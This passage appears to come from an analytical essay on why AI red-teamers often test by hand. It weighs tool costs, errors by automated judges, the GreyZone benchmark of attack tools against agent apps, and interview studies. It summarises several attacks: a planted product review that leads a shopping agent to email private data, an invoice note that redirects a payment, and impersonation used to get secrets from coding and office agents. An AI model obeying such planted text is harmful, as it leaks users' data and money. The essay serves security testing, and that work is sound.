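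For a small firm, the total bill may matter more than the price of each attempt. At 15 cents each, the 7,727 trials in Dreadnode's case study would cost about $1,160, or about $60,000 a year if repeated weekly. No small firm would make that many attempts by hand, so automation could increase its spending even though each attempt would be far cheaper. Rawat and colleagues warn that continuous testing soon becomes expensive and forces a choice between coverage and spending. They recommend prioritizing attacks that are both likely and severe.

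A firm that follows this advice would spend $780 a year on computing for a hundred well-chosen attempts a week, plus the cost of set-up and any repairs. The same attempts by hand would take five hours a week and cost $26,000 a year. Computing costs are therefore a good reason for a small firm to limit the size of its automated tests, but not to do regular testing by hand.

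## Whether testers can trust what the tools report

A tester who knows how to automate her attacks, and would save money by doing it, may still not trust the results. Her distrust could be reasonable, because a tool can miss a real weakness (a false negative) or report one that doesn't exist (a false positive).

If the tool misses a way to get the discount code, the online shop launches its chatbot without knowing that it can leak the code. If the tool raises a false alarm, a tester spends a morning investigating a leak that never happened. After a few such mornings, she may stop reading the reports.

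A tool can also miss a weakness because it never sends an attack that works, or because it sends one and fails to detect that it worked. A better judge would fix only the second problem.

### Four kinds of judge

The simplest judges search for particular words. They are cheap to run and easy to inspect, but they ignore context. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model replied that it was willing to produce unethical content. The judge recorded a refusal because its rule counted any reply containing "unethical" as one. Another judge searched for a certain name followed by a colon and missed a successful attack because the model had left out the colon.

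A classifier copes better with rewording, but attacks often produce strange replies, unlike the ones in its training data.

A general language model used as a judge can follow a long conversation and apply a rule written in plain English, but it can also misapply the rule. In another of Brokman and colleagues' examples, the attack asked for two answers from the target, which gave a refusal followed by a harmful answer. The judge noted the harmful content but marked the attack as failed because the reply contained a refusal.

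The fourth kind of judge checks what the system did. If an attack aims to make the shop's chatbot issue a refund, a short program can look for the refund in the payment records. Such a check is hard to fool, but testers need access to the records and have to write a new check for each goal. It is also of little use when the harm is in the text itself, as with a phishing email.

### How often judges are wrong

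Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu tested four open-source tools in the second half of 2024: garak, PyRIT, Giskard, and Meta's CyberSecEval. They ran about 5,000 attacks against four language models and labelled more than 1,000 replies by hand to check the tools' verdicts. The highest error rate in detecting successful attacks was 37%, for garak. In one group of tests, garak reported a success rate of 23% with a margin of error of 26 percentage points, so the true rate could have been anywhere from zero to almost half. PyRIT, which used language models as judges, was the most reliable of the four.

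Brokman and colleagues got these results with garak 0.9 and PyRIT 0.2, and both tools have changed a great deal since. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* now explains how the project records the accuracy of its detectors, including precision (the share of alarms that are real) and recall (the share of real successes that the detector catches). Users can look for evidence that a particular detector works before relying on it.

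The choice of judge still matters, though. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) found that the success rates scanners report can vary by up to 33% in either direction depending on the judge. A developer who switches judges between two tests could easily mistake the resulting change in the success rate for an improvement in her chatbot. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft raise a similar concern about published comparisons. They argue that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on "apples-to-oranges comparisons" or poor measurements.

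Judges also differ in which error they tend to make. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that take speech as input, people labelled 500 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge flagged 183 of the 186 unsafe replies, but also 43 of the 314 safe ones (14%). It apparently flagged those 43 because of their topic, since all of them began with a clear refusal and then discussed the subject harmlessly, for example by explaining how to prevent the crime.

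In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two experts labelled 270 replies. By their labels, the judge missed 26 unsafe replies and wrongly flagged about ten safe ones. The paper gives these errors as 9.6% and 3.7%, but those are shares of all 270 replies. Its other figures imply that about 195 replies were unsafe and 75 were safe, so the judge made both errors at the same rate, about 13%. There were more misses only because more of the replies were unsafe.

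In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated 6,642 replies from four open-weight models, all flagged as harmful by an automated judge. They considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful, though the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless replies. On a sample with equal numbers of each, four other automated judges did little better than chance. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed on the wrong answer.

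That sample was unusually hard to classify because selecting replies that a judge had already flagged removes most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to classify and make up the bulk of an ordinary test. People didn't rate any of the replies that the first judge had passed, so the study measures false alarms much better than misses. It is good evidence that testers should read flagged replies before accepting a judge's verdict, but it doesn't show that judges are right only half the time in normal use.

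Disagreement between judges can also look worse than it is. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 score 112 replies from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Depending on the pair, two judges gave the same score 41% to 60% of the time. But most of the disagreement was about whether a refusal was flat or polite, which hardly matters to a tester looking for failures. All three judges agreed on the four clear jailbreaks, which is encouraging but not conclusive because the pilot had only 15 conversations.

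Judges seem to do better when they have a record of what an agent did. In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), people checked two judges' verdicts against records of the agents' actions and agreed with 94% of one judge's verdicts and 98% of the other's. In every disagreement, the judge had recorded a success although the agent never took the harmful action. Since the samples contained equal numbers of reported successes and failures, these percentages may not apply to a test in which nearly every attack fails.

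One tester quoted in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) complained that "we don't have scrutiny of how good these judges are". There is more scrutiny now, but it mostly covers particular judges on particular models. Someone testing a bank's chatbot still has to check how well the judge works on that chatbot's replies.

### Why rare successes produce so many false alarms

Even an accurate judge can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose a program makes 10,000 attempts and 1.97% of them succeed. The judge catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 2% of the failures. The table shows the results, rounded to whole attempts.

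| | Attack succeeded | Attack failed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge raised an alarm | 177 | 196 | 373 |
| Judge raised no alarm | 20 | 9,607 | 9,627 |
| Total | 197 | 9,803 | 10,000 |

More than half of the 373 alarms are false, even though the judge classifies 98% of the attempts correctly. Failed attempts outnumber successful ones by about 50 to 1, so a small error rate on the failures produces as many false alarms as real ones. If half of the attempts succeeded, the same judge would raise 4,600 alarms, and 98% of them would be real. Alarms are therefore less reliable when a system is well defended, because fewer attacks succeed.

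The false-alarm rate matters most here. With the error rates from *SARSteer*, the judge would catch 194 of the 197 successful attacks, but only about one in eight of its roughly 1,540 alarms would be real.

A tester who needs a minute to read each reply could check the 373 alarms in about six hours, while reading all 10,000 replies would take her 167 hours. The alarms are therefore still useful as a list of candidates, even if most turn out to be false.

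Checking for misses takes much longer. Only about one in 480 of the unflagged replies is a success, so she would have to read for eight hours, on average, to find one. The 20 misses may not matter if they came from the same weakness as some of the 177 successes the judge caught, but one of them could be the only sign of a second weakness, which would matter a great deal.

The example also distorts the attack success rate. The judge's figure is 3.73% of attempts, almost twice the true 1.97%. A tester who knows her judge's error rates can correct it:

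true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (3.73% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or 1.97%. But the result is sensitive to the assumed false-alarm rate. If she believed that rate was 3%, she would estimate a success rate of only 0.84%. Error rates can also change when the target changes. If a developer rewrites the chatbot's refusals so that they explain more, a judge like the one in *SARSteer* may raise more false alarms, which would make the chatbot look less safe than before.

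A program that makes many attempts at one goal is more likely to report a false success. If a judge wrongly flags one safe reply in 1,000, then 10,000 attempts on a perfectly safe target would produce ten false alarms on average, so a program that keeps trying until a reply is flagged would almost certainly report a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examined a method called Best-of-N, which makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N appeared to be the most successful attack, but it came last after the researchers corrected for false alarms. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

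### GreyZone: four tools and 46 scenarios

Researchers can measure how often a tool succeeds without relying on the tool's own judge if they check what the system did. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for four tools: PyRIT, Promptfoo, Dreadnode's tool, and DeepTeam, another attack framework. The researchers work at the National University of Singapore and took no company money for the project.

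The researchers built 46 scenarios around ten open-source applications developed by others, whose AI agents do tasks such as writing code, sorting email, trading shares, running a smart home and paying bills. They kept the applications' normal permissions and workflows but replaced some outside services with simulations. In one scenario, the attacker is a seller who can post a product review. A customer's shopping agent reads the reviews, and the attack succeeds if the agent emails the customer's private data to the seller.

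Each tool attacked every scenario three times, for 138 runs per tool. It could send up to ten messages per run when messaging the agent directly, but had only one try when planting text for the agent to read. The researchers reset the application before each run. After each run, a separate program searched the application's records for evidence of the harm, such as an email containing the protected data or an unapproved sale.

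| Tool | Successful runs, out of 138 | Scenarios broken at least once, out of 46 | Average time per run | Average tokens per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PyRIT | 35 (25.4%) | 15 | 120 seconds | 12,070 |
| Dreadnode | 35 (25.4%) | 15 | 68 seconds | 18,400 (estimate) |
| Promptfoo | 35 (25.4%) | 14 | 133 seconds | 18,790 |
| DeepTeam | 29 (21.0%) | 12 | 123 seconds | 19,400 |

The four tools did similarly well and mostly broke the same scenarios. Together they broke 18, and all four broke 12 of those. Every tool broke the same seven scenarios in every run, and these account for 21 of the 35 successes for each of the three leading tools. A tester who used both PyRIT and Dreadnode would have broken 17 scenarios. Adding Promptfoo would have raised the total to 18, and adding DeepTeam as well would not have raised it further.

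No tool broke any of the 14 scenarios in the banking, smart-home and server-management applications, even though the target models weren't especially strong. Eight of the ten applications ran on GPT-4.1 mini and two on Claude Haiku 4.5, both small models from 2025.

Some successes were partial. In one scenario, the attacker could steal three protected facts, and a run that extracted only one still counted as a success. PyRIT earned full marks in 29 of its 35 successful runs, Dreadnode in 27 and Promptfoo in 25.

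The computing cost very little. At GPT-4.1 mini's prices, PyRIT's use of the model would have cost between half a cent and two cents per run. All 138 of its runs would have cost less than $3 and taken less than five hours. Dreadnode was faster on average mainly because of one application, a social-media agent, where it took 24 seconds per run and the other tools took between nine and 12 minutes. These figures leave out the human work of writing an adapter to connect each tool to the scenarios and a check for each scenario. That work was probably much more expensive.

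### Why the attacks failed

Zhou and colleagues describe three of Promptfoo's attacks in detail. In the first, it posed as a colleague and tried to get a secret key from a coding agent. The agent refused the first request but later agreed to run a harmless-looking login test. Promptfoo adapted sensibly, using the error message from that test as an excuse to ask for more, but the agent didn't reveal the key in any of its ten replies.

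The attack on the banking assistant failed for a different reason. Promptfoo wrote a note on an invoice to make the assistant pay an attacker named Alice instead of the real supplier. The assistant chose Alice as the recipient and then asked the user to confirm the payment. The test ended there, and the attack counted as a failure because no money had moved. Promptfoo's instructions had mentioned the confirmation step, but its note didn't address it. A person might have noticed that requirement, though nobody tested this.

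A tester at the bank would surely want to know that a note on an invoice can change who gets paid, even if a careful customer would catch the change. A judge that read only the chat might well have counted this attack as a success. The check on the payment records was more accurate about the stated goal, but a tester who looked only at its result would have missed the warning.

In the third attack, Promptfoo got an office assistant to fetch a confidential memo from another agent and share it with an ordinary employee. The assistant refused at first, but complied after Promptfoo, posing as the employee, claimed to have a manager's approval, which the assistant never verified. Yet Promptfoo failed on this scenario in all three runs in the main experiment. Chance could easily explain this. If an attack works one time in four, three runs will all fail 42% of the time. Testers should therefore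 be cautious about taking three failed runs as evidence of safety.

The rules of the experiment may also have limited the tools' performance. When a tool planted text, it had one try and couldn't revise its attack based on what the agent did. OpenAI's GPT-Red outperformed people partly because it could test its attacks first. Another tester might have configured the tools better.

Attacker models can fail in ways that look like resistance by the target. Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues trained their own attacker because ordinary models refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. In early runs of 30 turns, the attacker gradually drifted from its goal, and by the end it was thanking the target for its thoughtful insights. A report that counted only successful attacks would have made it look as if the target had resisted in those turns.

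### What GreyZone shows about misses

The tools failed in about three-quarters of their runs, but this figure doesn't measure the share of weaknesses they missed. The study had no human testers for comparison, so nobody knows how many of the 28 unbroken scenarios could have been broken.

The 18 scenarios that at least one tool broke give a better measure of how often the tools miss weaknesses, because all of those agents had one. Even with three runs per scenario, PyRIT and Dreadnode each missed three of the 18 (17%), Promptfoo missed four (22%) and DeepTeam missed six (33%). Those are minimum figures, because any weakness that all four tools missed isn't among the 18. A tester who gets a clean report from one of these tools therefore has good reason to keep looking.

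GreyZone covers false alarms in less detail. Zhou and colleagues recorded the tools' verdicts separately from the checks, but they didn't publish how often the two disagreed. That rate would be very useful to anyone choosing a tool, and the researchers presumably have the data.

### What security staff say about automated tests

In 2026, the security company Cobalt surveyed 455 security professionals about penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on an organisation's software. *Cobalt study says automated AI tests miss key flaws* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 78% of respondents' teams had experienced critical false negatives from automated scanning tools. Support for fully automated testing had fallen from 29% in 2025 to 9%, and 47% preferred a hybrid of automated and human testing.

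The accounts differ on what these numbers measure. Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* says in its summary that 78% of teams "have experienced false negatives from automated tools", without the word "critical". It describes the 20-point fall as a drop in the share who prefer full automation. *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%* (Muncaster, 2026) describes it as a fall in the share of organisations "relying entirely" on automation. These claims differ because an organisation can rely on a method its staff don't prefer, and Cobalt's own wording is safer to use.

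Whichever wording is right, the 78% includes teams that noticed one miss in several years as well as teams that notice one every week, so it doesn't measure the share of weaknesses that tools miss. The question also wasn't limited to tools like garak and PyRIT, and most scanners that security teams use look for ordinary software flaws.

The drop from 29% to 9% is too large to be chance. With about 450 people in each survey, random variation would account for roughly five points either way. But some of the change could come from who answered, because the surveys had different respondents and the 2026 group included a small number of Cobalt's customers.

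Cobalt also has a stake in the answers, since it built its business on tests led by people. Its chief information security officer, Andrew Obadiaru, told reporters that "elite human expertise remains foundational" to finding the most complex flaws. Cobalt has since launched Autonomous Pentest, which it says delivers findings within 24 hours, so it now profits from automation as well.

In the survey, security staff's support for using automated testing in low-risk environments rose by 22 percentage points to 47%. Many respondents apparently trust a tool with routine checks but don't want it to be the only test of an important system. That is sensible because the tools miss things, and it leads to hybrid testing rather than purely manual work.

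Most players on Crucible worked by hand, but distrust of the tools can't explain much of that. The flag shows whether an attack worked, so a player doesn't have to trust a judge. If her script misses the solution, she loses a little time and can go back to typing. Distrust is a more plausible cause among consultants, who have to sign a report and may lose a client over a weakness they overlooked.

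### What manual testers miss

Manual testers miss weaknesses too. On Crucible, more than half of the manual efforts failed. Many of those players gave up early, but consultants also run out of time, and their clients don't know what they would have found with another week.

Customers aren't always happy with human testers, either. In an earlier Cobalt survey of 150 senior security leaders, only 36% were fully satisfied with their current penetration testing provider (*pentesting pulse report reveals widening satisfaction gap*). This doesn't measure accuracy, because people can be dissatisfied with the price or the wait. Cobalt was also promoting itself as an alternative to traditional providers.

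Even careful readers disagree about individual replies. The two experts who labelled replies for *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* reached a kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If one expert's labels had been the standard, the other expert would have made a fair number of "errors". Some of the mistakes attributed to automated judges in studies probably involve replies that people would also disagree about.

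Manual testers' misses get less attention because they are harder to see. A program logs every attempt, so anyone who later finds a weakness can check whether the program tried the right attack and whether the judge misread the reply. A manual tester usually records what worked and forgets much of what didn't. Cobalt's summary has no figure for human testers' misses to compare with its 78%. Teams also tend to learn that a tool missed a weakness when a person finds it afterwards, so a survey of teams that combine tools and people will naturally collect many reports of people catching what tools missed.

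Testers can estimate how much both methods miss. They can plant known weaknesses in a test system and see who finds them. They can also use the overlap between two independent tests, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some and counting how many of those turn up in a second catch. Suppose a person finds 12 weaknesses in the shop's chatbot, a program finds ten, and six appear on both lists. The program found half of the person's 12. If it also finds about half of all the weaknesses, the total is about 20. The person therefore missed about eight and the program about ten, including about four that neither found.

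The estimate works only if a weakness found by one method is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, some weaknesses are easy for any method to find, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. GreyZone's four tools overlapped so heavily that the estimate would suggest they had found nearly everything, which would be a risky conclusion to draw about the 28 scenarios they never broke. A person and a program probably differ more than two programs do, so comparing their lists should give a better estimate.

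## Norms of craft and the fit between tools and daily work

A red-teamer may know how to use an automated tool, be able to afford it and trust its results, but still attack models by hand because she prefers to or because the tool doesn't suit her job. Her preference may reflect norms of craft, which are what testers value and what others reward them for. The online shop's tester, for example, may enjoy outwitting the chatbot, and her colleagues may admire a clever conversation more than a long log. The tool is a poor fit if she would happily let a program do the typing but has a task that she can't yet describe to it.

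### Telling the two explanations apart

Both explanations predict that people will work by hand, so counting manual testers can't show which is right. The table lists some observations that could.

| What happens | If norms of craft are the cause | If poor fit is the cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tester gets a tool that suits her task | She keeps working by hand | She soon starts using it |
| She moves from exploring a system to retesting it | She still works by hand | She switches to a program |
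| The work becomes unpleasant | She becomes keener to automate | Nothing changes until the tool or the task does |
| She gives up on a tool | She goes back to typing | She adapts the tool or builds another |

The best test would be to give testers a tool already set up for their own targets and see how many still used it after three months. Nobody seems to have tried this. Most of the evidence comes from interviews, in which people may give respectable reasons for their habits, such as that a tool doesn't work, rather than admit that using it would be boring.

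### Attacking models for fun

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when there were few tools for automating such attacks. The researchers approached the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaks and asked them to suggest others. The interviewees included researchers, students, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

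Most of these red-teamers attacked models in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" one asked. Another described a trance of trial and error in which he would spend an hour or two on something he hadn't meant to try. Some played games, such as getting the model to explain how to raise the dead, and they would have little reason to play if a program could win overnight.

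Attackers also earned attention from one another. One interviewee's post of a rap song that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *Canterbury Tales* reached about 100,000 people. Attackers swapped tricks on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, and took care to credit each other's ideas. One interviewee compared the process to improvised theatre because everyone kept varying the same idea. Some called prompts spells and models demons. Inie and colleagues call this an "alchemist mindset", in which people combine things without knowing why they work.

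Most interviewees kept no organised record of their prompts or the model's replies, though many thought they should keep one. A program can't easily reuse attacks that exist only as screenshots scattered across several websites. Even one professional red team, which had used a methodical framework from academic research on older kinds of AI, started over when it turned to language models and collected techniques from Twitter.

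Inie and colleagues list "manual" among the defining features of red-teaming, but they acknowledge that automated attacks existed and say they were interested in people who wrote their own prompts, so the list isn't evidence that most red-teamers work by hand. One of them, Derczynski, also helped write the paper on the scanner garak, so he evidently doesn't think testing has to be manual. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, a summary of the study, distinguishes red-teaming, which focuses on exploration and novelty, from benchmarking, and a program could also pursue those goals.

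The study is good evidence that enjoyment drew many of the first people to this work, but weaker evidence about people who now do it for a living, because it focused on prominent members of what was largely a hobbyist scene.

Norms of craft most plausibly explain manual attacks on Crucible, where few players used programs even though the challenges suited them very well. Someone who enjoys puzzles may not want a script to solve them. But some people enjoy writing the script, and nobody has asked Crucible's players which they prefer.

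### Rewards for novelty

Testers may also avoid tools because they get more credit for new attacks than for old ones. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, quote a red-teamer in China whose manager told the team to use its imagination. The manager assumed that engineers had already blocked any working strategy documented online. Ren and colleagues write that employers often encourage red-teamers, openly or implicitly, to invent new attacks instead of thoroughly testing known weaknesses.

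It is risky to assume that published attacks no longer work, because developers don't fix everything they read about and a later update can undo a fix. A manager who makes that assumption would see almost no value in a scanner with a fixed set of attacks.

Companies that offer bug bounties usually pay only the first outsider to report each flaw, so running the same scanner as everyone else earns little. But this doesn't favour manual work in general, because a program that tries thousands of new variations may well find a flaw before a person does.

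Contests don't always reward originality. The contest Nasr and colleagues studied had prizes for brevity, and one participant in Gray Swan's late-2025 contest had much success with a single template. On Crucible, players get the same flag whether they invent a trick or borrow it.

Researchers' taste for novelty favours automation. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, which draws on interviews with 22 people who make or reuse collections of attacks, concludes that they prioritise finding new ways to break a model over studying the circumstances in which harm might occur. One interviewee, a machine-learning researcher, disliked projects that consisted of rewriting prompts because he thought they contributed little technically. Researchers like him get more credit for a new search algorithm than for attacking a model by hand, which helps explain why most published work on red-teaming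 is about automated methods.

### The comparison with content moderation

Some researchers argue that people should stay at the centre of red-teaming even when programs could replace them. In *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025) identify three common arguments for automation: it saves time and money, it spares people harmful material, and it lets companies test many systems in a standard way. They accept these benefits but want automation to support three qualities in human testing.

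- **Proficiency** is the skill that testers build through practice. A tool could train newcomers on material of gradually increasing severity, or write variations on an expert's prompts.
- **Agency** is a tester's power to make meaningful decisions about the work. A program could handle the obvious cases and leave the doubtful ones to her.
- **Adaptability** is the ability to respond to new technology and local circumstances. A standard set of attacks may miss a harm that depends on a particular community's norms.

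Zhang and colleagues base much of their argument on content moderation, in which people or programs remove harmful posts from social media. Companies first hired moderators, then turned to automation because they considered human review too expensive. The researchers write that it remains unclear whether automation made moderation more effective. The pressure to review more posts faster contributed to high staff turnover, and moderators sued for better support. Automated systems also removed pictures of women breastfeeding and missed hate speech on Facebook during the crisis in Myanmar.

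In content moderation, a job related to red-teaming, automation could give moderators more work, for example by wrongly flagging harmless posts about LGBTQ+ topics that they then had to review. In earlier research by some of the same authors, many moderators had access to automated tools, including ones that limited their exposure to harmful content, but some struggled to fit them into their routines.

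The comparison with content moderation works well for false alarms, which waste a red-teamer's time just as they waste a moderator's. It works less well for workload, because a social-media company has to deal with whatever its users post, while a red team decides how many attacks to send and can leave most of the replies unread.

Zhang and colleagues have no data on whether red-teamers lose skill when they automate. A researcher could test this by training two groups of beginners, one with tools and one without, then asking both to attack an unfamiliar model by hand. It would also matter which skills red-teamers lost. If programs become much better than people at writing attacks, testers can lose some practice at that without much harm. They will still need to recognise strange replies that nobody set the program up to detect, and they may learn to do this by writing attacks and reading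 the replies.

The argument also does not fully explain the adoption gap. Zhang and colleagues recommend hybrid testing, so a tester who fully agreed with them would still use programs for part of her work.

### Sparing people harmful material

Red-teaming can harm the people who do it, which is a reason to automate it even where programs find somewhat fewer weaknesses than people do. In *When Testing AI Tests Us*, Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025) point out that red-teamers, unlike content moderators, help to create the harmful material they see. A red-teamer may have to think and write like a white supremacist, get the model to respond in kind, document the result and start again. Red-teamers have reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts.

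Pendse and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a character in virtual reality. Participants showed signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real. The effect was weaker but still present when they communicated with her only through text. But reactions to red-teaming vary. Red-teamers in an Anthropic study felt positive about their tasks, and nobody has established how common serious harm is.

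Working conditions probably explain some of the difference between these accounts and the enthusiasm of the early hobbyists. Someone playing at home can pick an amusing goal and stop when she likes, while an employee assigned to test for violent or sexual content may have little choice about either.

Automation relieves a red-teamer of playing the attacker, but it can increase the amount of harmful material she reads. Suppose she writes 100 requests a day and 5% succeed, so she reads five harmful replies. If a program sends 2,000 requests with the same success rate and an accurate judge picks out the successes, she has 100 harmful replies to check. She could read a small sample instead, or use a tool that softens what she sees. Zhang and colleagues, for example, suggest making realistic images look more like drawings.

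People may also have to label harmful material before an automated judge can be trained to recognise it. One researcher told Ren and colleagues that this labelling was mentally exhausting and that it supplied the training data for automated labelling tools. He described protecting red-teamers with such tools as a chicken-and-egg problem. But many teams can use a judge once it is trained, so total exposure to such material could still fall.

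### Red-teamers in China

Ren and colleagues give the most direct account of why people don't use automated tools. They interviewed 17 people in China who attacked generative AI systems or did closely related work. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions, and their main counts cover the other 15. Eleven of those 15 had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available.

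A red-teamer at a social-media company called the tools "not consistent with our needs" and said that some harmful content required human judgement. Two others complained about errors rather than fit, calling the tools "low performance" and "not accurate". None of the published reasons is a preference for manual work. Such a preference is unlikely, since many of the interviewees found the work distressing and most of their companies offered no formal psychological support.

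One tester at an outsourcing firm did find a use for automation when he wanted to feed large amounts of misinformation to the models he was testing. His scripts could collect it from the web, but convincing examples were scarce. He realised that ChatGPT could rewrite one good example in many ways, and the whole team adopted the method after he suggested it. By his account, his team then began to lead the exercises in place of the blue team, the people defending the system. This is one story, told by the person who had the idea, but it is what the fit explanation predicts, because the team did not hold on to manual work once it had a program it could use.

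Late testing made tools less attractive. Eleven interviewees said red-teaming usually began only after developers had built the product, and four said it sometimes began just before release. This left little time to connect a tool to a new system. It also made serious findings unwelcome, because fixing them could delay the launch. On the fifth day of one test, a manager hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. Another team found that it could interfere with a weather-forecasting system, and the organisation's leaders ordered the team to stop.

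A manager who wants fewer findings has no reason to pay for a program that would produce more. This incentive is unrelated to pride in manual work.

Some companies had reduced red-teaming to checking lists of banned words. At the social-media company, four people divided a list among themselves and discussed only the words on it. On a government project, an outside expert received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 terms and helped write prompts to test whether the system would repeat any of them. Ren and colleagues describe this as work aimed at satisfying regulators, which leaves other harms unexamined.

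A program could do this job very well, because the goal is fixed and a simple search of each reply shows whether a banned term appeared. At one minute per term, a list of 5,000 would take a person about 83 hours, while a program could probably finish it overnight. The study doesn't say whether the expert's team used a program. If the team worked by hand, it can't have been because the job was poorly suited to automation.

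The sample has several weaknesses. All 15 participants worked in China, their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year's experience of red-teaming. Only two were women. Five were university researchers, whose needs may differ from those of company testers. The researchers recruited people through social networks and asked them to suggest others, so some participants probably knew each other and shared opinions about tools. Even if the sample had been random, the true share of hopeful non-users could have been anywhere from about 48% to 89%. The published reasons for rejecting tools also aren't linked to specific ones, so they may not apply to current versions of garak or PyRIT.

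### What a program needs before it can start

A person can explore a system without a fixed goal. Suppose the shop's tester chats with its assistant about a late parcel, and the assistant promises delivery by Friday with no basis for that date. She wonders what else it would promise, and a few messages later it offers her a refund that the shop doesn't owe, although nobody had asked her to test refunds.

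If she wants a program to investigate further, she has to prepare three things:

1. **A stated objective.** "Find something wrong" gives an ordinary attack program too little to work with. She might write "get the assistant to promise a refund for an order that doesn't qualify".
2. **A reachable interface.** She used the chat window on the website. The program needs its own connection, a test account with suitable orders, and permission to send hundreds of messages.
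3. **A rule for success.** The assistant may write, "I'm sure we can sort out a refund." She has to decide whether that counts as a promise and explain her decision to the judge.

The program can then try many more variations than she could. But she could write the objective only because she had already found the problem. By then she may have enough evidence for her report, so the extra preparation makes sense only if she wants to know how often the assistant fails or whether a later fix works.

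Feffer and colleagues found a similar difference between the instructions organisers write for people and for programs. People usually receive an objective, sometimes with suggested topics or strategies, and often a list of things they mustn't do. In one exercise, the objective was simply to make the AI behave badly. Attacker models usually receive a role, a goal and exact formats for their input and output. Some of these instructions exceed 500 words. After they finish, people often mark whether an attack worked, while many automated methods give the attacker a numerical score after each try.

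The mismatch between the tools and testers' daily work has shrunk. A coding agent could read a shop's refund policy, suggest ten objectives and draft a rule for judging each. The tester would still have to check that the objectives mattered and that the rules matched what the shop wanted, but she wouldn't have to write the first draft herself.

Preparing a test can also take time away from testing. Dheekonda and colleagues write that testers spend more time connecting attacks, alterations and judges than probing their targets. Dheekonda also helped write Microsoft's account of its red-teaming, so he knows the work first-hand, but the paper doesn't measure how testers spend their time. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) similarly complains that most tools are research code that isn't regularly maintained or designed for large professional tests. That is probably still true of many programs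 released with academic papers, but it doesn't describe garak, PyRIT and Promptfoo well in late 2026.

### Work that suits a program

The 22 people interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* did work that suited automation much better. Twelve had created their own collections of attacks, and ten had reused existing ones. Twenty thought of red-teaming as a search through a vast number of possible prompts. They wanted to cover as many of them as they could, and they measured their results by attack success rate and variety. Nineteen worked only with single messages, which are easier to automate than conversations.

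Many had too much material to handle by hand. One had helped run several competitions, including one that produced more than two million conversations. Reading those at one minute each would take one person about 16 years of full-time work.

The testers had trouble deciding what counted as a successful attack. Two were unsure whether a model that supplied the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song had broken copyright law. One couldn't easily judge prompts about smoking cannabis because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. Testers also disagreed about whether it was harmful for a model to answer a request for bomb-making instructions with fictional ones that would never work. One interviewee dealt with this kind of problem by reading some replies himself, looking for patterns, and using them to write instructions for an automated judge.

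Access could also be a problem. One researcher's lab lost access to OpenAI's models after the company flagged the lab's tests as a breach of its terms of use.

This group supports the fit explanation, because people with a clear objective and a large volume of work relied heavily on programs. But the study recruited people who had published collections of attacks or done research on them. All had a background in computer science, and fifteen were PhD students. They may have automated because the task called for it, but also because they knew how to or because their field rewards it.

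### Rejecting public tools and building private ones

In *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) studied work related to red-teaming. In the summer of 2024 they interviewed 12 people, mostly at technology companies, who tested language-model systems for representational harms, such as demeaning a social group or failing to recognise that it exists. Researchers have published many datasets and programs for measuring these harms, but no more than two of the 12 used any one of them.

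All 12 had rejected a public tool because it wasn't specific enough. One needed tests for conversations at work, but the public ones covered general chat. Some distrusted the measurements, and others didn't know how to use them. One pointed out that after running a tool "you end up with a number" and still have to decide when that number is a problem.

Sometimes a useful tool didn't meet the employer's requirements. One company had promised to keep its customers' data in-house, which ruled out some tools. Another couldn't use certain datasets because of their licences. A third wanted a small set of tests that the product had to pass after every change, as in ordinary software development, but an employee there couldn't see how to reduce a large public benchmark to the 30 cases that mattered.

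Lack of time was another obstacle. One research scientist said it was hard to find time to search for a suitable tool, and added that "usually we end up making our own thing". Many of the others had also built their own tests from private data. So testers who reject public tools don't necessarily return to manual work, and poor fit may explain why someone doesn't use garak without explaining why she doesn't automate.

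These practitioners wanted to use public tools, which is evidence against norms of craft as the explanation in their case. But measuring stereotypes is different from attacking a model, and the study can't show how common these problems are. Harvey and colleagues got one interview from 73 unsolicited emails and found the other participants in other ways. They warn that people who had struggled with public tools were probably more likely to take part.

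### How Microsoft's red team changed

Microsoft's AI red team started with manual testing. Between 2021 and October 2024, it carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, the number of products and the growing range of possible harms made fully manual testing impractical, so the team built its own tool, PyRIT, which its members now use heavily.

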